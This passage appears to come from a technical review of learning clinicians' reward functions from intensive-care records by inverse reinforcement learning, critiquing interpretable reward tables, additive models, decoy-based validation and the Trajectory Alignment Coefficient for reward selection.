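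Adversarial IRL can split the learned reward into a potential-shaping term and a part that depends only on the patient's state. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez constrained the state part to be a table. Intensivists had told them in interviews that they think of measurements in discrete terms, such as acceptable or concerning blood pressure, so the table divides each measurement into low, medium and high. The program learns the cut-offs between these ranges along with the rewards.

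A table covering every measurement would be enormous, so the researchers consulted clinicians and kept five: mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, lactate (which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) and creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail). Three ranges for five measurements give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, each with its own reward. A penalty on non-zero rewards left about 73 combinations with rewards not close to zero. The other 170 or so are hard to interpret, because a reward near zero can mean either that doctors are indifferent to a condition or that too few patients had it to outweigh the penalty.

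The table has no entry for drug doses, so it could not have revealed the goal of keeping the vasopressor dose low, which Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used as their own example of an unstated goal.

The imitation policy matched doctors' actions in 73.7% of held-out steps. The policy from an unrestricted reward, a neural network with no table, matched 71.1%, and the one from the readable table matched 64.4%. Most errors fell on a neighbouring dose, and agreement was lowest at high doses. Both reward-based policies started from the imitation policy, which may account for some of their agreement with doctors. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez describe the distribution of actions as hugely imbalanced, so a rule that always picked the most common action might have done well too.

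To check whether a simple table could summarise the unrestricted reward, they fitted a decision tree with 243 end points to it. The tree's typical error was 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the rewards had been spread evenly over that scale, always guessing 0 would have given an error of 0.58. The intensivist therefore reviewed a different reward that matched doctors less well than the unrestricted one, rather than a simplified version of it.

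### What the intensivist accepted and rejected

He looked at the cut-offs and at the rewards themselves.

| In the learned table | The intensivist's response |
|---|---|
| More reward for higher blood pressure and urine output | Agreed that this is the goal of treatment |
| Range for high blood pressure | Made sense to him |
| Cut-off for low urine output | Matched the level at which he would act |
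| Cut-off for low blood pressure, near 47 | Lower than he expected, but plausible as a level to avoid |
| Cut-offs for heart rate, lactate and creatinine | Differed from his; he suggested that the treatments mainly target blood pressure and urine |
| Direction of reward for heart rate, lactate and creatinine | Fitted his idea of better health |
| Some middling rewards where creatinine counted for more than blood pressure | Ran against his intuition, since these treatments do little for creatinine |

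The specialist explained the cut-off near 47 by suggesting that a doctor might act at a blood pressure of 55 to keep it from reaching 47. This is sound in theory, because a reward function describes which states are bad, and a doctor who plans ahead will act before the patient reaches one. But the same reasoning should apply to urine output, where he approved the cut-off because it matched the level at which he would act. Since he accepted both a cut-off that matched his threshold for action and one that lay below it, it is unclear which cut-off he would have rejected.

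The low cut-off may also be an artifact of the model's form. If doctors tolerate a pressure of 55 because vasopressors have side effects, a reward that depends only on the patient's state will make 55 look acceptable and set the cut-off lower. The records are not enough to determine whether this explanation or the intensivist's is right.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez offer a different explanation for each creatinine result. They suggest that its signal was weak because the treatments do not directly control it, that its trend pointed the right way in places because doctors may be protecting the kidneys implicitly, and that it outweighed blood pressure in others because the reward only approximates the doctors' behaviour. Any of these explanations may be true, but all of them came after the results, and together they could account for almost anything the program produced.

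### Rerunning the program to find the noise

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also compared several runs of the program. Combinations with rewards close to +1 or −1 were similar from run to run, while those with small or intermediate rewards changed order.

Rerunning the training on the same records tests for noise, because only random elements change, such as the network's starting values and the simulated patients it draws. If two combinations swap places between runs, the records did not determine their order, and there is no point in asking a specialist what the order means. The test takes computer time but no clinician's time, so researchers can blank out the unstable entries before anyone reads the table.

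The intensivist's objection about creatinine concerned the intermediate rewards, which changed between runs, so the entries that puzzled him may have been noise. Comparing the runs before he reviewed the table would have saved him some trouble.

The remaining entries may be stable for reasons other than doctors' aims. Every run used the same patients, measurements, penalty and kind of imitation policy, and any of these can produce the same pattern each time. This may be why the ventilator study's variable rankings were similar under learned and equal weights. Refitting the model on different random samples of patients would be a stricter test, because it would also expose patterns that depend on which patients were included.

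The stable entries are also the least informative. The lowest reward in the table went to patients with low blood pressure, low urine output and a high heart rate, a combination that intensivists already know is bad. The cut-off for low blood pressure was near 47, so few half-hour periods can have fallen into that range. Most decisions probably concern patients in the middle of the table, where the order of the rewards was unreliable.

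### How surprising is it that all five trends looked right?

The reward moved in the medically sensible direction for all five measurements. If each trend were equally likely to point either way and the five were independent, the probability of getting all five right by chance would be 1 in 32, so the result would be fairly good evidence that the program had learned something.

The five measurements are not independent, however. When a patient's circulation fails, blood pressure and urine output fall while heart rate, lactate and creatinine tend to rise. A program that picked up only a general difference between sicker and healthier patients would get all five directions right or all five wrong, so its chance of a perfect score would be one in two. If the five behaved like two independent groups, the chance would be one in four.

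Clinicians had also helped choose the five measurements, so everyone knew beforehand which direction was healthy for each. There was no irrelevant measurement to which the program could have given a large reward. A column of random numbers would have provided one, and a trend in that column would have cast doubt on the trends in the others. Finally, each measurement appears with 81 combinations of the other four, so readers looking for a trend have to overlook exceptions, and they can overlook more of them when they expect the trend.

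Only one specialist read the table. He knew that it came from the program, and he had no second table to compare it with. His approval shows that he found the learned table acceptable, but he might have equally accepted a table that contained no information from doctors' decisions.

### A blinded test with decoy tables

Statisticians face a similar problem with graphs. Li, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, point out that people will almost always see a pattern in a plot. They cite a published case in which researchers saw separate groups of genes in a plot although the groups did not differ in gene expression. To address this problem, statisticians can use the lineup protocol, in which they hide the real plot among others generated from data with no real pattern. An observer who has not seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If there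 are m plots, a random guess is right with probability 1/m.

The same procedure would work for reward tables. An intensivist who had no part in designing the model would receive 20 tables, one of them real, and choose the one that best expresses intensivists' goals. A guess would succeed 5% of the time. Using several readers makes the test more powerful. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) defines the p-value for several observers as the probability that at least as many would pick the real plot by chance as actually did. If three intensivists each saw a separate set of decoys and two picked the real table, the probability would be 3 × (1/20)² × (19/20) + (1/20)³, or 0.7%.

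What the result shows depends on the decoys. Researchers could make some decoys by shuffling the treatments among patients and running the whole program, including the imitation step, on the altered records. If readers could not tell the real table from these, the doctors' decisions would have had no visible effect on it. Harder decoys would contain rewards that fall as a standard severity score rises. A reader who could tell the real table from the shuffled decoys but not from these would have shown that the table separates sick patients from healthy ones. Only success against the severity decoys would suggest that it holds something more specific about how doctors weigh one problem against another.

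Decoys must also look like the real table. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) points out that if a graph's designer colours the real data differently from the null data, the difference is part of the design, and a viewer's ability to see it proves nothing. Here, a decoy with rewards in all 243 cells would stand out beside a real table with rewards in about 73. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) discusses evidence from lineup research that null plots are hard to match to the real one in every feature not under test.

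Before seeing any table, readers could also write down their own cut-offs and rank a few patient conditions from best to worst. They then couldn't accept 47 as a level to avoid after expecting a higher number, unless they had already distinguished between a level that calls for action and a level to avoid.

### Inspection as a starting point and a safeguard

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez intend the table as a starting point from which clinicians can define and quantify a reward, and they intend human inspection to catch a reward that makes no sense. This is a more modest claim for inspection than validation. They acknowledge that many reward functions explain the same behaviour, and they use this freedom to pick one that people can read. They concede that other readable rewards might also fit, a possibility that a 2021 study of the same condition examined.

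The creatinine entries support this argument. A specialist noticed that the table sometimes put creatinine ahead of blood pressure, which the matching rate of 64.4% would not have revealed. The fault can't be dismissed as harmless potential shaping, because the table's rewards depend only on states. An unrestricted network with better action matching could contain a worse fault that nobody would find.

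Inspection can catch only faults that are visible in the reward. The sepsis reward of Raghu and colleagues would have passed inspection and still led to undertreatment of severe cases. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also report that seeing the table made the intensivist more confident in choosing a reward for reinforcement learning, but an unblinded reading of one table is weak support for that confidence.

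In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), Doshi-Velez and other colleagues later looked for a small set of clinical situations in which clinicians make very different treatment choices. They traced the effects of those choices and derived recommendations for those situations only. A specialist can compare such a recommendation with what they would do for a particular patient, which is probably easier than judging an abstract score.

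### What doctors knew that the records omit

Doctors at the bedside can notice confusion or cold skin, which a database may not record. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that clinicians rely on such factors, and that the "clinician policy" in their data mixes the decisions of many people. Benac and colleagues, a team that includes Doshi-Velez, name the hypotension study among the analyses that this problem affects. Their two-phase method looks for the smallest patient-specific adjustments that make doctors' decisions look nearly optimal.

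The first phase is ordinary IRL, which gives one reward r̄(x, a) for all patients, where x stands for the recorded measurements and a for the action. The second phase freezes that reward and adds an adjustment for each hospital stay n:

r_n(x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ_k κ(x, μ_k) z_n(k, a)

Each μ_k is a reference point among the possible measurements. κ is 1 at that point and falls towards 0 as x moves away from it. z_n(k, a) is therefore an adjustment for or against one action, in one stay, when the patient's measurements are close to that point. The program improves the match with doctors' actions while penalizing large values of z. Another term keeps the policy without adjustments close to its first-phase version, so that any improvement has to come from z. The sum of the absolute values of z, averaged over stays, measures how much information may be missing.

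Benac and colleagues first tested the method on simulated navigation tasks where they knew the answer. The program received only an agent's position and had to account for turns that depended on hidden facts. One hidden yes-or-no fact produced adjustments of size 1.1 or 1.2, and two independent facts produced adjustments of size 2.7.

They then applied it to 1,684 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the same hospital's database, in which the patient had low blood pressure. The four possible actions were no treatment, a vasopressor, fluid, or both. They hid some measurements from the program to imitate gaps in the records.

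| What the program could use | Match before adjustment | Match after | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 clinical variables and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

Hiding the informative variables more than doubled the adjustment, and hiding the weakly predictive ones as well made almost no further difference. This comparison between rows supports the method because it shows that the size of the adjustment depends on how much useful information the program lacks.

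The 5.63 in the top row is the figure that bears on the real records, but it is harder to interpret. With 30 reference points and four actions, the program has 120 adjustable numbers for each stay, while an average stay has only about 59 recorded decisions. The penalty keeps most of these numbers small, but they can still reflect inconsistent treatment as well as missing information. If two doctors would treat the same patient differently, the program needs the same kind of adjustment as if one doctor had seen something the chart omits. Benac and colleagues decide between these explanations by assuming that the doctors were nearly optimal.

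The match after adjustment doesn't help to decide either, because it was about 90% whatever information the program was given. Benac and colleagues compare it favourably with earlier results of 50–60% on the same task, but their program had fitted its adjustments to the same decisions used to measure the match. They also report one set of demonstrations per experiment, without error bars.

A null model would give a baseline for the 5.63. Researchers could keep the same patients, replace the doctors' actions with random draws from the first-phase policy, and rerun the second phase. Those draws would use no information outside the records, so any adjustment would be a response to randomness alone. If the adjustment were near 5, the hospital result would be weak evidence of missing information. If it were near zero, the doctors' decisions would contain a pattern that neither the recorded measurements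 nor chance explains, though that pattern could still reflect differences between doctors.

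## Low blood pressure again: equally accurate models that disagree about what doctors want

*Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) studied the same treatment decisions with 29 measurements, compared with five in the table that Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez showed to their intensivist. It fitted two kinds of reward function to the same hospital records. Both led to policies that matched doctors' actions about 75% of the time, but one reward function implied that doctors want lactate to rise and patients to lose consciousness, and the other implied the opposite.

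Chang and colleagues concluded that the second model had recovered doctors' goals. They relied on a simulation whose true reward they had written themselves, and on a comparison with medical guidelines.

### Rewarding the predicted result of a treatment

A doctor who starts a vasopressor at a mean blood pressure of 55 is thinking of the pressure an hour or two later. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, built this idea into IRL. Their reward for giving treatment a to a patient with history h is

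R(h, a) = w · E[Y(a) | h]

where Y(a) stands for the patient's measurements at the next step after treatment a, E is the expected value, and w holds one weight per measurement. In their example, a cancer doctor wants to reduce both tumour volume and side effects, so both weights are negative. A larger weight on tumour volume describes a doctor who treats more aggressively. They call the method counterfactual IRL because the program must estimate what would have happened under treatments the patient did not receive.

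Rewarding the next state instead of the current one does not change which policies are best, for the same reason that potential shaping does not. Over a long stay, the discounted totals differ only in scale and in a term for the starting state. The change helps with fitting because the program can compare the results of the doctors' choices with the predicted results of the alternatives.

With a single weight, a measurement can only be better when higher or better when lower. Chang and colleagues replaced each weight with a curve:

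r(s') = f₀ + f₁(s'₁) + f₂(s'₂) + … + f₂₉(s'₂₉)

Statisticians call this form a generalized additive model. A curve can peak in the middle, as it should for body temperature, and a specialist can read the curves one at a time. For comparison, Chang and colleagues fitted a linear version in which every curve is a straight line. Neither version lets one measurement change another's effect on the reward, and neither has a term for drug doses.

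They trained both versions with adversarial IRL, the same method as the earlier hypotension study. In the first half of training, a penalty that gradually shrank to zero kept the policy close to one that imitates doctors.

### The causal assumptions

Sicker patients receive more treatment, which can make treatment look harmful. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues weight each recorded step by P(a)/π(a | h), the overall frequency of the action divided by its estimated probability for a patient with that history. Suppose doctors use a vasopressor in 20% of all steps, but in 80% of steps for one kind of patient. Among those patients, each treated step has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each untreated step 0.8/0.2 = 4. After weighting, treated steps make up 20% of the group, matching the overall rate.

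The correction works under three assumptions, which Bica and colleagues also make:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the one that the treatment would have produced in that patient anyway.
- Overlap: every treatment has some chance of being the doctor's choice in every situation.
- No hidden confounders: the records include everything that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

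Overlap fails if doctors always treat a mean pressure of 40, because there are no untreated patients to weight. Hidden confounders are hard to rule out in clinical care, and action matching does little to reveal them. Benac and colleagues tested this in a cancer simulator by hiding information from the learning program. Ordinary IRL matched 93.7% of the simulated expert's decisions when only one weakly predictive variable was missing, and still matched 87.9% when the program saw only the time step.

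### A test with a known reward

For their simulation, Chang and colleagues used an existing model of sepsis with 1,440 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. It tracks heart rate, systolic blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose in coarse steps. They wrote one true reward with curves and another with straight lines, calculated the best policy for each reward, and generated 5,000 trajectories from each policy. They note that these rewards may make no clinical sense. The straight-line reward, for example, favours low blood pressure and high glucose.

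They then measured how far each learned reward was from the true one by rescaling the learned curves to fit the true curves as closely as possible and adding up the remaining gaps. Gaps at values that occurred often counted more, and a total of zero means a perfect match.

| True reward | Discount factor | Linear model | Additive model | Additive model, reward on current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
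| Curved | 0.9 | 0.471 | 0.282 | 0.358 |
| Curved | 0.5 | 0.547 | 0.345 | 0.421 |
| Straight | 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.073 | 0.210 |
| Straight | 0.5 | 0.343 | 0.195 | 0.234 |

In all four tests, the additive model came closer to the truth when it used the next state. Chang and colleagues do not report the distance for a reward that contains no information, so it is harder to judge how close the model came. The linear model's curves in the first row came out flat, so its distance of 0.471 is roughly what such a reward would get. The additive model's distance of 0.282 is about 40% lower. Its policy earned a total reward of −0.894, almost the same as the expert's −0.883, so a policy can be nearly perfect even when the reward curves behind it are still far from the true ones.

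The last row is more worrying because the linear model reversed the slope for glucose even though it had exactly the right form, since the true reward was a set of straight lines. The error didn't show in its policy's score, which was 0.343 ± 0.003 against the expert's 0.345 ± 0.005.

Chang and colleagues also added a feature of pure random noise to make the task harder. The true reward does not depend on it, so its learned curve should be flat. They show the curves for the four vital signs but not the one for noise, and they do not discuss how any of the models used it. The noise curve would have been useful because its height would show how tall a curve can get when the true reward does not depend on the feature. Readers could then discount any other curve of similar height.

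The hospital analysis has no noise feature. Adding one would take little work, but a column of independent random numbers would be an easy test to pass. A harder test would use an invented measurement that rises and falls with blood pressure but that no doctor ever saw. If the program gave this column a large reward, that would show it can reward something that only correlates with a goal.

### What the simulation leaves out

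The simulation shows that the method can recover the general shape of a simple additive reward under favourable conditions. The expert was optimal, Chang and colleagues knew the discount factor, and they gave the program the simulator's true transition probabilities. In the hospital, the doctors were not perfect, the team set the discount factor to 1, and a neural network predicted the next state from the records.

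In the hospital analysis, the discriminator can learn to recognise forecasts, which it could not do in the simulation, because it compares real measurements that followed the doctors' actions with forecast measurements that followed the policy's actions. Forecasts usually vary less than reality, so an extreme value suggests that a step is real, and the discriminator may reward it for that reason alone. Chang and colleagues chose a training method that made the forecasts more diverse, which may reduce this problem, but they do not test for it.

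The simulation also does not test the assumption of no hidden confounders, although the simulator is well suited to doing so. Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2020) explain in *POPCORN* that the simulator's creators masked two of the patient's variables to produce strong hidden confounding. Repeating the experiment with those variables masked would show how much the learned curves change when the assumption fails.

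### The same accuracy from opposite aims

The hospital data came from 9,404 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, each with at least two treatments in the first 72 hours. Chang and colleagues divided the stays into two-hour steps, each with 16 possible actions that combined one of four fluid levels with one of four vasopressor levels. The linear model matched 74.8% of the doctors' actions and the additive model 74.7%, a difference well within the margin of error, but the two models learned very different reward functions.

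| Measurement | Additive model rewards | Linear model rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | Low values, with a large drop above 2 | High values |
| Consciousness score | Alert patients | Patients in a coma |
| Potassium | Values up to about 5 | High values |
| Systolic pressure | Higher values | Lower values |
| Urine output | Higher values | Lower values |
| Heart rate | Slower rates | Slower rates |

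All seven methods scored between 72.0% and 74.8%, including one that copied doctors without learning any reward. The comparison didn't include a policy that never treats, which might have scored nearly as well. In the similar group of patients that *POPCORN* describes, about 85% of hourly steps had no treatment. If treatment in one hour were independent of treatment in the next, 0.85² = 72% of two-hour steps would have none. The figure for Chang and colleagues' patients could be lower, because they selected patients who received treatment, or higher, because treatment tends to continue from one hour to the next.

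The policies also differed from doctors in ways that the accuracy figures don't show. The linear policy prescribed fluids but not vasopressors, the other treatment under study. The additive policy used both, but more often and in higher doses than doctors did. Chang and colleagues suggest that the forecasting model may predict a visible effect only when the dose is large.

Removing the penalty that keeps the policy close to imitation cut the additive model's accuracy from 74.7% to 12.9%. Removing any other component lowered it by at most 0.3 percentage points. The paper acknowledges that a policy can get good accuracy from the imitation penalty and early stopping alone, so the 74.7% is not evidence for the reward. The 12.9% is not clear evidence against it either, because without the penalty the training may have gone wrong before it found a reasonable reward. A better test would be to train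 a new policy on the finished reward with no imitation. It would also help to see the curves from the 12.9% run, because if they looked just as sensible to a doctor, sensible-looking curves would be weak evidence for a reward.

### How correlated measurements reverse a sign

Chang and colleagues believe that when a linear model has to fit a relationship that is not a straight line, it compensates by changing the signs of correlated measurements. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the true reward falls by 2 as soon as creatinine rises above normal, with no further fall after that, and also falls by 0.1 for each unit of lactate above normal. There are three kinds of patient:

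| Patient | Creatinine above normal | Lactate above normal | True reward | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ill | 1 | 1 | −2.1 | −3 + 0.9 = −2.1 |
| Very ill | 2 | 4 | −2.4 | −6 + 3.6 = −2.4 |

The linear model fits perfectly with weights of −3 per unit of creatinine and +0.9 per unit of lactate. The creatinine weight overstates the harm of high creatinine, and the positive lactate weight corrects the total. A specialist who reads the weights will conclude that doctors like high lactate.

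This explanation is plausible for the hospital data, but it cannot account for the reversed glucose slope in the simulation, where the true reward was linear. Signs can evidently flip for other reasons too.

Additive models can suffer from the same problem. In the example, an additive model could learn the true curves, but it would fit equally well if it assigned the whole reward to creatinine and left lactate flat, or if it gave lactate a rising curve and made the creatinine curve steeper. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) reports an experiment with seven features, some of them strongly correlated, in which only three directly determined the outcome. An ordinary additive model failed to identify those three, but versions that penalized either the correlation between the curves or their size succeeded.

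The choice of fitting program also matters. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) fitted several additive models to records of criminal defendants. Models with similar accuracy differed on whether race affected the predicted risk of reoffending. One program showed almost no effect, probably because it favours the most informative features and gives little weight to others that correlate with them. The hospital study used only one kind of additive model, so it doesn't show whether another would have produced the same 29 curves.

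Sign reversals also complicate the hospital result of Bica and colleagues, who used a linear reward to study antibiotic decisions for 6,631 patients. They found the largest weights on temperature and white blood cell count, which they considered consistent with guidelines. But their plot shows only the size of each weight, not its sign, so it would look the same if the reward favoured fever.

### Guidelines as the standard of comparison

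Chang and colleagues compared the curves with normal ranges for each measurement. Most of the ranges came from health websites for the general public, such as Healthline and WebMD, and one came from Wikipedia. They mostly describe healthy adults, whereas the study concerns what doctors try to achieve with fluids and vasopressors in the next two hours. For example, the additive model's reward for bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble, falls when bilirubin rises above 1.2, which matches the normal range. But these treatments do not lower bilirubin within two hours, so lowering it is an odd goal for someone choosing a dose. The intensivist in the earlier study objected to creatinine for a similar reason.

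A match can also be accidental. Chang and colleagues report that the reward for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys clear, drops sharply around 8, close to the upper limit of 8.5 in their list. That limit is in millimoles per litre, but American hospitals usually record the test in milligrams per decilitre, where the same limit is about 24. If the curve uses milligrams per decilitre, the drop falls within the normal range and the agreement is a coincidence.

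Their other standard was a reward that the *POPCORN* team had designed with a critical care physician. It gives the maximum of 1 when the next mean blood pressure is at least 65, and less below that, down to 0 at pressures under 30. The additive curve also rises above 65, but it falls above 100. Chang and colleagues count this as agreement with a normal range of 65 to 100, although the physician's reward, as *POPCORN* describes it, stays at its maximum at every pressure from 65 up.

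The physician's reward also allows a somewhat lower pressure in patients who produce enough urine. An additive model cannot represent this rule, because its blood pressure curve is the same for every patient. The comparison for lactate used a separate reward, which the *POPCORN* team had written for a different experiment. That comparison can therefore test whether the lactate curve has a reasonable shape, but not whether the model weights lactate correctly relative to blood pressure.

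### Deciding what counts as an artefact

Chang and colleagues treat an additive curve as a recovered goal when it agrees with the guidelines, but they treat several disagreements as faults of the method. The model gave a high reward to systolic pressures near 200, which they attribute to the tendency of tree-based models to stay flat. It also gave a high reward to low blood oxygen, which they call "likely another artifact". They say that a heart rate of 20, which the model also rewarded, is probably too low for a reward, but they don't explain the result.

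The oxygen curve shows the difficulty most clearly. The reward is high at low oxygen levels and drops sharply just above 100. Chang and colleagues take the drop as confirmation that doctors avoid giving too much oxygen, but they dismiss the high reward below 80 as an artefact. Both features come from the same model and data, so the only reason to trust the drop and not the high reward is that the drop agrees with what they already believed.

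Expectations may have influenced the model too. The researchers chose one way of rescaling the measurements over another because it gave "more meaningful results". If "meaningful" meant closer to medical expectations, that choice produced some of the later agreement.

The artefact explanations may well be right. But if researchers accept every match with guidelines and explain away every mismatch, the learned reward will always seem to agree with guidelines, whatever it favours. They also defeat one purpose of learning rewards from records, which is finding where practice differs from the textbook. Bica and colleagues hope such findings will help update guidelines. A high reward for a systolic pressure of 200 could be one such finding, since doctors sometimes allow very high pressure after a stroke to keep blood flowing to the brain.

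An odd curve can reflect either real practice or data processing, and Chang, Tan and colleagues give an example of each from intensive-care records. In their model of mortality, predicted risk dipped at systolic pressures near 175, 200 and 225. They attributed the dips to human intervention, presumably because doctors act when the pressure passes a round number. Predicted risk also dropped sharply at 332 on a measure of lung function. They traced this drop to a data-processing step that had filled in the average value for healthier patients who had never had the test. Checking where the values came from, as they did here, is a better basis for calling something an artefact than its disagreement with a guideline.

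Researchers could avoid selective explanations by fixing a rule before they see any curves. They would write down the expected direction and threshold for each measurement, and which measurements the treatments can affect. They would hide any part of a curve that is based on fewer than a set number of patients, or that changes when they refit the model with another program or another sample of patients. They would ignore curves no taller than the one for a noise feature. Everything left would count, whether or not it agreed with the guidelines, and a clinician would look up the patients behind each remaining unexpected result. The rule would have to apply equally to welcome results, so if the plateau near a systolic pressure of 200 rests on too few patients to keep, the fall in reward above a mean pressure of 100 might have to go as well.

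## Ranking outcomes: measuring whether a reward function orders cases as a person does

Both hypotension studies checked whether the parts of a learned reward function (a cut-off, a curve, the sign of a weight) looked right. A person can also judge whole cases without seeing the reward function. For example, a doctor decides which of two patients' stays went better, and a program adds up the reward in each stay and checks whether the one the doctor preferred has the higher total. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turned this comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, for engineers who have to choose a reward function on behalf of an expert.

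### Counting the pairs that agree

The score is Kendall's tau-b, a measure of agreement between two rankings that allows for ties. For each pair of trajectories that the person has compared, the program works out both discounted totals and notes which is higher. Then

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The score runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one.

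Suppose an intensivist compares ten pairs of stays and prefers one stay in each pair. The reward function ranks seven pairs the same way and two the opposite way, and gives equal totals to the stays in the last pair. The score is (7 − 2) / √(10 × 9) = 5 / 9.49 = 0.53. Without ties, the score is the share of pairs ranked the same way minus the share ranked the opposite way, so a score of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs are ranked the same way.

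The person can also compare gambles. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a self-driving car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. These four options form six pairs, and the reward function agrees with most people on the other five, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. A system built on this reward function would start a trip whenever the chance of a crash was below one in six, but the score gives this disagreement the same weight as any other.

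### Which changes leave the score alone

Muslimani and colleagues prove that multiplying the reward function by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the score. Potential shaping also leaves the score unchanged, provided that the two trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. As in the two-state patient example, shaping changes both totals by the same amount, −Φ(starting state), which cancels when they are compared. The doctor who rejected R' after reading it would give R and R' the same score if he instead ranked patients with the same starting state.

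Ranking can also reveal that a reward function gets the first choice right but the order below it wrong, which action matching misses. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward function that orders them A, C, B. One of the three pairs is reversed, so the function scores 0.33.

This solves only part of the identifiability problem. The score no longer penalises a reward function for harmless differences, but it can't distinguish between functions that order the ranked cases identically and differ otherwise.

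The guarantees also assume that all trajectories start in the same state and never end, but patients arrive in different states and their stays end at different times. In the two-state example, a patient who arrives with low pressure and recovers at once earns 9 under R and 4 under R'. A patient who arrives stable and then swings back and forth earns 5.26 under both, so the two reward functions rank the patients in opposite orders. Because stays differ in length, adding 1 to the reward for every hour favours long stays and can also change the ranking.

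### Choosing a reward function for a toy task

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its goal is to be free of hunger for as many of its 200 time steps as possible. In each round, a participant saw two reward functions, each made up of four numbers, and picked the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Each participant completed four rounds under each of three conditions. A choice was successful if agents trained on the chosen function did better than agents trained on the other.

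| What participants saw | Successful choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 65% | 3.19 |
| The functions and their scores | 93% | 1.96 |
| The functions, their scores and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The first row again shows how little people learn from reading a reward function. Although the specialists had only four numbers to read, 55% of them did no better than chance.

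The other two rows are weaker evidence than they seem, because no expert took part. The researchers produced the "expert" ranking from the task's own measure, the number of steps without hunger, and then used the same measure to decide which choices were successful. Participants could succeed by picking the higher score, so the study mainly shows that the score predicts how well agents will do when the ranking behind it is correct. The choices were also easy, because in 11 of the 12 pairs one function's agents averaged 30 to 52 steps without hunger and the other's averaged fewer than two.

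### Tuning eight weights for a lunar lander

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, harder test. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must touch down between two flags. The weights covered distance from the pad, speed, tilt, leg contact, the use of two kinds of engine, crashing and landing safely. This time the preferences came from a person, one of the researchers, who watched 148 pairs of video clips and chose the better clip in each pair. All participants could see each clip's total reward under their current weights, and six of the 11 also saw the score.

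Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts in the group with the score and 20% in the group without it. Workload was 2.81 with the score and 4.07 without it. The difference in landings comes from very few people. Without the score, one participant's agents landed 99% of the time and the other four participants' agents never landed. The published p-value of 0.042 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same 11 results gives about 0.08.

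The individual results also show how well the score predicts success when the candidates are closer together.

| Reward function | Score | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator's own | 0.62 | 100% |
| A participant with the score | 0.62 | 100% |
| A participant without the score | 0.68 | 0% |
| A participant with the score | 0.73 | 17% |
| A participant with the score | 0.81 | 99% |

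The second and third functions in the table are nearly the same. Both give 10 for a safe landing, −10 for a crash, 1 for leg contact and the same penalty for distance. The third also subtracts 0.1 for every step in which an engine fires and penalises tilt more heavily. Firing one engine for a hundred steps would cancel the reward for a landing, which may be why the craft never landed. The ranked clips didn't expose this problem, and the third function scored higher than the second.

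### Training on the score

Participants who saw the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues had a program do the adjusting. A count of agreeing pairs changes in jumps, which gives a training program no hint about which small change would help. They replaced the count with a smooth version, Soft-TAC:

average over pairs of y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second, and G₁ and G₂ are the two total rewards. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. As α grows, the average approaches the original score if there are no ties. The experiments used α = 1.

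The usual alternative to Soft-TAC is to fit the Bradley–Terry model. The two methods differ most on pairs where the reward function strongly contradicts the person's ranking. If the reward totals differ by 5 in the opposite direction to that ranking, the gradient with respect to the difference has a magnitude of 0.99 under Bradley–Terry and 0.0002 under Soft-TAC. Such pairs therefore have little effect on the weights under Soft-TAC, which protects it against careless labels. But Soft-TAC can't distinguish a careless label from an expert's rare and correct objection, so the objection has little effect too.

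| Task | Source of preferences | Measure | Soft-TAC | Bradley–Terry | Designers' reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | One researcher, 148 pairs | Landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Ratings from 7 people | Return, higher is better | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | Ratings from 6 people | Return, higher is better | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
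| Gran Turismo 7 (racing game) | 1,429 pairs sorted by lap time | Lap time | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |

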